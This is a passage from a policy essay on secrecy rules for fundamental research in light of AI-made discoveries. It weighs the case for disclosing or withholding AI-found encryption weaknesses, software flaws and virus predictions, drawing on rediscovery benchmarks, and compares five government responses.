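Goldwasser supports some secrecy. She calls responsible disclosure "essential" for discoveries that threaten systems in use, particularly when engineers need time to prepare a fix, and she welcomes closer coordination between AI companies, security agencies and cryptographers. But she distinguishes this from slowing the research itself. People trust modern ciphers because experts have spent decades openly trying to break them, and she thinks AI can strengthen that process. She has long experience in cryptography, and also a commercial interest in public confidence in it, because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

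Anthropic and OpenAI cited her in their statement of 5 December and agreed that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If Reuters is right, both companies had already paused that research at the government's request. They may have been hinting that they disagreed with the pause, or thought a short pause was compatible with her argument.

Aaronson complained about secrecy that seemed to have no purpose. In late November he wrote that he was "virtually certain" AI companies were holding back important results in cryptography. Two days later, in *Every call* (Aaronson, 2026), he explained that he had specific information about one coming result, which would not endanger any current system, and only rumours about more dangerous ones. When people accused him of spreading panic, he replied that he had refused to lie when readers asked him directly,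 and that he did not understand why Anthropic hadn't released the lattice paper as soon as the rumours began.

Keeping the paper secret did let a false rumor spread. People on social media speculated that an AI company had cracked RSA, and Elon Musk wrote that he had heard this "from a few people". The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, who had a copy, could only assure them that the result did not concern RSA and ask them to wait. Anthropic may have wanted time for cryptographers to check the work, which is a good reason for a short delay even when a result is harmless.

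Soghoian objects more to how little the government has revealed about the other findings. NIST, which sets the civilian standards, did not name any affected algorithm in its statement of 3 December. He worries that frightened organisations will rush to replace their encryption, which costs more than a planned change and can take important systems offline. He also understands that the experts who know the details have promised to keep them secret and would lose access if they spoke.

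The argument for withholding the names is that attackers would learn where to look. Even the official advice may have given something away, since Valsorda drew his conclusion from the list of methods that the NSA wanted operators to remove. The names would add little for an organisation that can replace all its RSA and elliptic-curve encryption at once, but they would matter much more to a hospital network or an electricity company that has to decide which of several thousand devices to replace first.

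Soghoian also asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses. There is no public evidence that it did, but the agency breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, so it could have had a reason to keep such a discovery secret. The government uses a procedure called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose security flaws it finds. Soghoian thinks this process favours secrecy and probably does not cover attacks on the mathematics of encryption. If the NSA sees the AI companies' findings first, it could learn of a new attack before anyone who has to defend against it, and it might have no duty to warn them.

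## Whether the open-or-classified rule can survive AI discoveries

Although NSDD-189 did not apply to the encryption findings of 2026, they raise the question of whether its rule is a good one for discoveries that AI systems make. That depends on why the government should leave unclassified research alone in the first place. The directive gives part of the reasoning, and the Corson panel and later defenders of the policy supply the rest. Put together, the argument has five premises:

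1. Fundamental findings seldom have a direct military use.
2. Officials can identify sensitive projects before they fund them.
3. The government can classify the results of research it funds.
4. Openness helps the United States more than it helps its rivals.
5. Vague categories between open and classified research tend to spread and deter good work.

If all five are true, the rule follows fairly easily, because few results need secrecy, officials can find and classify most of them, and lesser restrictions aimed at the rest would do more harm than they prevented.

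### Four invented discoveries

Suppose an AI company in California is testing an unreleased model with its own money, and in one month the model produces four results:

- a theorem showing that a widely used method of encryption is much weaker than cryptographers thought
- a prediction that a certain kind of change would help an animal virus spread between people
- a design for a missile guidance part that performs better than those in service
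- a general class of software flaw, meaning a mistake that thousands of unrelated programs share, along with a way to search for it

| Premise | Encryption theorem | Virus prediction | Missile part | Software flaw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seldom of direct military use | Fails | Mostly holds | Fails, but not fundamental research | Fails |
| Identifiable before funding | Mostly fails | Partly holds | Holds | Fails |
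| Government can classify it | Only if it pays | Only if it pays | Only if it pays | Only if it pays |
| Openness helps the US more | After repair | Uncertain | Fails | After repair |
| Middle categories spread | Holds | Holds | Hardly matters | Holds |

The missile part is an easier case than the other three. NSDD-189 excludes industrial design and development from its definition of fundamental research, and the ITAR already require a licence to share such a design with a foreign person.

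### Whether fundamental findings have a direct military use

JASON defended this premise in 2024 by describing how technologies develop. It used technology readiness levels, a scale that runs from exploring basic principles to working systems. A military application may seem obvious at the first or second level, but JASON thought that real significance usually appears only around the fifth or sixth. Anyone who reads an early paper still has to spend a great deal of money to get that far, which is a natural barrier to misuse.

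JASON gave the example of invisibility cloaks. Physicists hoped that materials with an engineered fine structure could bend light or radio waves around an object, which would have had clear military uses. Cloaks of a useful size proved unfeasible, but the software and patterning methods that researchers developed for them helped improve antennas for 5G phones. If officials had closed off the field because of the cloaks, they would have delayed the antenna work without protecting a usable cloak.

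The virus prediction mostly fits this account, because someone would need a laboratory, skilled staff and a lot of time to test it. An AI model that also helped with the laboratory work would lower this barrier but not remove it.

The account fits the encryption theorem much less well. A proof may come with an algorithm, and an attacker who has the algorithm needs programmers and computing power but no factory. The software flaw takes even less work to exploit, because the model that found it may be able to write the attack. JASON allowed that there might be "rare instances" in which very early research needed protection. These instances will probably become more common, because AI systems are particularly productive in mathematics and software, where discoveries are easiest to turn into attacks.

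### Whether officials can identify sensitive work in advance

The White House directive told agencies to decide on classification before they award a grant, and to review grants periodically afterwards. JASON called the proposal cycle "the best, and perhaps only, opportunity" for the National Science Foundation to learn enough about a project. It suggested that the lead researcher list and assess the expected results and uses of her work, since she usually understands it best. Foundation staff would then check her assessment. Grants typically run for three to five years, and JASON thought a review at that interval was a good starting point because most technologies mature slowly.

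An AI company testing its own model writes no proposal for officials to review. Anthropic and OpenAI came across the encryption weaknesses while testing unreleased models, partly to learn what the models could do. Officials could also get no warning of a discovery made in federally funded research. Suppose a professor wins a grant in January to study a harmless question in number theory, and in March an AI model she uses for the project proves the encryption theorem. Her proposal gave officials no reason to worry, and her first annual report is not due for months.

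The number of AI findings also makes it hard to review each one. OpenAI released 372 mathematical results on a single day in October 2026. An official who needed one working day to assess each would take about a year and a half, and most of the results would turn out to be harmless.

Some sensitive discoveries can still be anticipated. A company that uses a model to try to break a cipher knows that success would be sensitive, so it can decide beforehand whom to tell. Nobody is likely to get a good design for a missile part without asking for one. The software flaw is the least predictable of the four, because a model could find it while doing routine programming for a customer. Review before funding is still worth doing, but it can't be the main safeguard when it is so hard to predict a project's findings from its subject.

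### Whether the government can classify the results

This premise was always limited to research the government pays for, and Donovan notes that industry and the defence sector do most American research outside the directive's scope. People involved in drafting NSDD-189 told him they had expected companies to pay for more university research and worried that this would leave the government with few ways to control the results.

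Donovan proposes putting more companies under contract. The government could pay for clearances and secure computers, and in return the companies would accept legal duties to protect certain results. For example, the NSA could pay an AI company to test ciphers under terms that made any successful attack classifiable from the start. Donovan acknowledges that some firms would refuse because they want to keep their freedom.

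A contract would work reasonably well for the encryption theorem if the company had planned to look for it, but it would not cover a flaw that the model found during other work. It could also shut out the people who made the discovery. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report published by Geo News, cites one source who said that some foreign cryptographers might have their own work classified and lose access to it. The report quotes no official on this point.

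The premise is also weaker than it looks for university research, because the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health have no officials who can classify new information as secret. Donovan wants the president to give that power to the heads of the agencies that fund outside research. He acknowledges that the agencies would need more staff and secure rooms, and that they might classify too much. Without such a change, the professor with the theorem might wait weeks while her agency looked for another agency that could decide whether to classify her result.

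### Whether openness helps the United States more than its rivals

Open discussion exposes mistakes early, which saves time and money. JASON argued that if research becomes secret too soon, ideas that can't work survive longer because fewer people can criticise them. Donovan retells physicist Richard Feynman's story about the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Staff separating uranium at Oak Ridge risked a serious accident because secrecy rules had kept the underlying physics from them. The danger lasted until Feynman and others persuaded the government to share it.

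Another of Donovan's examples is less favourable to openness. Erdal Arıkan, a Turkish mathematician and engineer, left the United States for lack of long-term support and later invented polar codes, which correct errors in transmitted data. The Chinese company Huawei used his work and became a leading supplier of 5G equipment. Donovan concludes that the United States should have funded Arıkan. That may be right, but the case also shows that a rival with strong engineers can gain more from open mathematics than the country that trained the mathematician.

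JASON thought that controls make most sense when the United States has a definite lead and room to slow down. If two countries are "neck and neck", the burden of controls may put the Americans behind. According to a source in Geo News, the pause in cryptography research had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If both figures are right and Chinese laboratories kept working on cryptography, the pause used up more than half of the lead in that subject. However, the 90-day estimate is for models in general, so it is weak evidence of who is ahead in code-breaking.

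Timing matters more for the encryption theorem and the software flaw than the original argument allowed. The United States depends heavily on the systems that both results would weaken, so it has a lot to lose if they are published before those systems are repaired. Publishing them after the repairs helps cryptographers and programmers avoid the same mistake. The Corson panel mostly compared open science with lasting restrictions. For a weakness that people can repair, it is more useful to compare publishing today with publishing in six months, but under the open-or-classified rule the government can require that delay only by classifying the result.

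The virus prediction is harder to judge. Health agencies everywhere could use it to watch for a dangerous strain, but there may be nothing like a repair that would make it safe to publish.

### Whether middle categories spread

This premise has the best historical support. Agencies' labels for sensitive unclassified information had multiplied before CUI replaced them, and the Defense Department had to remind its staff of NSDD-189 in 2008 and 2010. The National Academies later found that CUI had "blurred the lines for fundamental research". Donovan passes on reports from university officials that the Energy Department and others now treat almost all basic research as part of the grey area. These reports are second-hand but consistent with the earlier evidence.

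Restrictions on AI companies seem to be growing in a similar way. The reported requests to pause cryptography research led to proposals for wider restrictions within about two months. VandeHei also reported that the agency examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows and sometimes slows them, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compared this to "a secret regulatory regime", although he thought the government's handling of encryption was sensible.

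He may be right about encryption, but nobody outside the government and the companies can count these restrictions or tell whether they have spread to harmless subjects. The premise is a reason to keep any middle category small and visible, but not to rule one out, particularly when the alternatives are to publish a working attack at once or to classify research that the government does not own.

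### How long a secret lasts

Secrecy is worth less if other laboratories will soon find the same thing. The best evidence comes from software, where people who find a flaw usually report it privately and keep it under embargo until the software's maintainers have a repair ready. Lang (2026), who works on cryptography at the software company Red Hat, wrote to a security mailing list that independent groups using language models were reporting the same flaws within the embargo period. Replying in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Bagnall (2026) estimated that "maybe a third" of the valid security bugs in Samba, a widely used file-sharing program, were being reported more than once. The true rate of rediscovery could be higher, since someone who wants to use a flaw in an attack will not report it.

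Controlled tests also suggest that leading models tend to find the same vulnerabilities. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) gave eight AI agents code changes that introduced known vulnerabilities. The best four agents, one of which used a Chinese model, each found about three in four, with no significant difference between them. Three leading agents together found about nine in ten. The four weakest agents found only one vulnerability that the top four had missed. All eight missed the same 23 vulnerabilities, far more than would be expected if their errors were independent.

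Cheaper models can often repeat a discovery too. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested ten small or inexpensive models on real flaws that AI had already found. Together, the models found most of these flaws again, although no single run did. Repeating the runs and spreading them across different models both helped. The test made the task easier by giving the models the files that contained the flaws.

Other findings are harder to repeat. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) tested three models on six flaws linked to Anthropic's Mythos model, with three attempts at each flaw. The best, GPT-5.5, found three flaws and succeeded in only five of its 18 attempts. Claude Opus 4.7 found one, and the Chinese model Kimi K2 found none. Six flaws are too few to give a reliable rate, and newer models would probably do better. In the code review test, GPT-6 sol found 58 vulnerabilities that GPT-5.6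 sol had missed, and missed only four that the older model had found. A discovery that only the newest model can make may therefore stay secret until competitors release a model of similar strength, and then suddenly lose its protection.

It isn't clear how far this evidence applies to mathematics, where a proof may need an unusual idea. But Anthropic and OpenAI found their encryption weaknesses separately, and in October and November each published its own solutions to the same two famous problems. The companies are not completely independent, because rumours travel between them and knowing that a problem has been solved encourages others to try it. Even so, it would be unwise to assume a third laboratory could not do the same.

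Keeping the encryption theorem secret protects organizations only until a hostile group rediscovers it. If there is a 10% chance of that each month, the chance that no hostile group has found the theorem is 90% after one month, 0.9⁶ or about 53% after six months, and about 0.2% after five years. A large technology company that can replace its encryption in six months therefore has roughly an even chance of finishing in time, while a hospital network that needs five years has almost no chance.

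The 10% monthly rate is invented. The real rate would change over time, and public hints could raise it. If naming the affected cipher in an announcement doubled the monthly chance to 20%, the chance of keeping the secret for six months would fall to about 26%. This is the best argument for leaving the cipher's name out of early warnings, even though the name would help defenders.

The other discoveries would need different periods of secrecy. The makers of many programs could repair the software flaw within weeks, so even a short period would be useful. Health agencies might need years to prepare for the virus, and might never be able to say they had finished. With the missile part, there is nothing to repair, and secrecy serves to preserve an advantage. That advantage ends when a rival designs its own version, whether or not anything leaks.

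### Five possible responses

The government and the AI companies have at least five ways to respond. The table's first row describes an existing arrangement, and each of the other rows describes a response in the form that seems most workable.

| Response | Who decides | Authority | Review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control models, leave findings open | Developer, after the NSA decides which models count | Executive order of 2 June 2026, with voluntary participation | No known independent appeal |
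| Narrow grey area | Funding agency and researcher | Grant or contract terms | Negotiation before the award, then a public count |
| Tiered access | Independent committee | Agreements with the discoverer and each applicant | Appeal to a separate panel |
| Fixed delay | Discoverer | Custom, or a condition of funding | Outside experts approve any extension |
| Compulsory secrecy | Head of a federal agency | New act of Congress | Prompt hearing before a judge |

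### Controlling models instead of findings

The government could keep the open-or-classified rule for discoveries and restrict who uses the most capable models. The order of 2 June already provides for voluntary review before release and authorises the NSA to determine when a system has become a "covered frontier model" (Klare, 2026, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*).

Similarly, Donovan would rather have strong rules for particular uses of AI than change how the government treats all research, though he recognises that AI can assemble scattered public information faster than a team of graduate students. One decision about a model could also prevent thousands of dangerous answers, which is more practical than judging each answer.

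But a developer makes some of the most important discoveries in its own tests, before release. By the time the NSA reviews the model, the company may already have the encryption theorem, and controls on customers don't settle whether the company should publish it. Competitors may also be close behind. Klare quotes Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon official for cyber policy, who thinks China "may be closer to developing its own Mythos" than many American policymakers hope.

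Supporters can reply that even a few months give defenders a head start, and the same order called for a clearinghouse where the government and companies would find and fix software flaws together. This reply is good for the software flaw, which customers might otherwise discover within days of the model's release, but weak for the theorem.

### A narrow grey area

The government could instead revive the Corson panel's grey area for a few projects. JASON's version has two levels. For "sensitive" projects, the foundation could change the scope of the work, ask for more frequent reports or require better security in the laboratory. JASON considered these measures compatible with the fundamental research exclusion. For "highly sensitive" projects, the foundation could bar certain people or require approval before publication, and the exclusion would then no longer cover those projects. JASON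 expected few projects to be sensitive and even fewer to be highly sensitive.

Officials have an incentive to put too much in such a category, because they are more likely to be blamed for a leak than for a discovery that never happened. Universities may then refuse the money, as some have already said they would. The Corson panel's time limit on review and regular count of restrictions partly address this problem. An agency could add a rule that every restriction lapses unless an official renews it with written reasons.

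These safeguards would help the professor with the federal grant but would not bind the California company, because it has no grant to attach them to. China also has several strong laboratories, so nobody could be confident for long that the theorem met the panel's condition about sole sources.

### Tiered access

Tiered access suits the virus prediction best because the company could help researchers without releasing the details to everyone. A committee like the one at IBBIS, which holds sensitive data from AI-assisted biology, could give the details to vaccine researchers and public health laboratories while everyone else saw only the general finding.

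Two of the obstacles from the bird flu dispute remain. A country may withhold its own data if the committee rejects its scientists, and the committee may need export licences to show unpublished details to foreign experts it has approved.

Commerce could fix the licensing problem by exempting vetted sharing of information about biological hazards, much as it already exempts some reports of software vulnerabilities. The political problem would remain, but a committee that shares the details with most of the laboratories that need them is still more useful than one that can't share them at all. If the committee published its criteria, its decisions would be easier to challenge.

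### A fixed delay

Under a fixed delay, the discoverer tells the people who can fix the problem and publishes on a date announced in advance. Security researchers often allow about 90 days for software fixes. The discoverer needs no new legal power to do this, and a company with a publication date has a better claim to the EAR's exclusions than one that withholds a result indefinitely.

AI makes it harder to choose how long to delay disclosing a flaw. Frequent rediscovery is a reason to keep delays short. However, Bagnall points out that language models make it easier to build an attack from a repair or an announcement, so it is dangerous for one program's maintainers to publish a repair long before the others do. Coordinating repairs for a flaw in thousands of programs means telling a very large number of people in confidence, and any of them could leak it.

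Encryption raises the hardest objection to a fixed delay. A one-year delay would give attackers a working method while hospitals and electricity companies are still replacing equipment, but a delay that lasts until everyone has finished is hardly fixed. One reply is to have outside experts, such as the group of 21 cryptographers that has offered to advise on disclosure, approve extensions of a few months at a time, so that the people who benefit from secrecy don't make the decision. The experts could also release the theorem in stages, starting with which systems are affected and how urgently users need to act, and ending with the method.

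This would probably be the best response to the encryption theorem. It uses the period when secrecy is likely to hold, and it requires someone to explain publicly why secrecy should continue.

### Compulsory secrecy by statute

Congress could let an agency order private discoverers to keep certain results secret. It might extend the Invention Secrecy Act to discoveries that nobody has tried to patent, or create a category like Restricted Data for attacks on encryption. Either change would supply the legal basis that the NSA's reported proposals appear to lack.

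Geo News reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said encryption is a special case in which the government is right to decide "who sees what when". His company's cooperation does not determine what others should be required to do, and a law would also bind researchers who disagree with him.

"There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," Soghoian told Reuters. He expects foreign AI companies to do whatever research American ones cannot. A compulsory order would also have to overcome the First Amendment's strong presumption against prior restraint.

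Defenders of a statute can argue that an order lasting six months would help many organisations replace their encryption, even if a Chinese laboratory found the same theorem in the seventh month. The statute could also require the agency to justify each order to a judge within days, and make orders expire automatically. Companies might be better protected under such a law than they are now, when officials can make private requests and a company that refuses may fear an export directive.

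That is a strong argument for clear procedures, but it does not remove the danger that the power will grow. Agencies' use of invention secrecy orders has grown quickly since 2020. The NSA would also have a conflict of interest, because it might want to use an attack that it suppressed. If Congress passed such a law, it would be safer to give the decision to an official outside the NSA and limit the law to results that defeat systems people currently use.

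### Three senses of survival

The open-or-classified rule no longer describes what the government does, and it was never very accurate. Contract clauses, controlled unclassified information (CUI) rules and bans on foreign partners all restrict unclassified research. With AI, the government has also made private requests to companies, and these requests are harder to see than the other restrictions.

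The open-or-classified rule can survive for federally funded research because the EAR and the ITAR give much of it legal effect. Chemists and engineers with ordinary grants still have good reason to want it. It would work better if agencies planned for sensitive results that appear mid-project. The professor who unexpectedly proves the encryption theorem needs an official she can call that week, with the authority to classify the proof or tell her she is free to publish it.

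The rule can't simply be applied to private AI laboratories. Read literally, it would require the California company to publish every fundamental finding the government had not classified. The government usually cannot classify what it does not own or control, so the company would have to release the encryption theorem immediately. Even Goldwasser, who opposes slowing legitimate research, wants engineers to have time to prepare.

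A private laboratory could still adopt the rule's presumption in favour of openness by publishing fundamental findings unless there was a specific danger. Anyone who wanted to withhold a finding would have to give a reason and a date for reconsidering. Anthropic and OpenAI have given a reason for keeping their encryption methods secret, and they could also set a date for reconsidering that decision.
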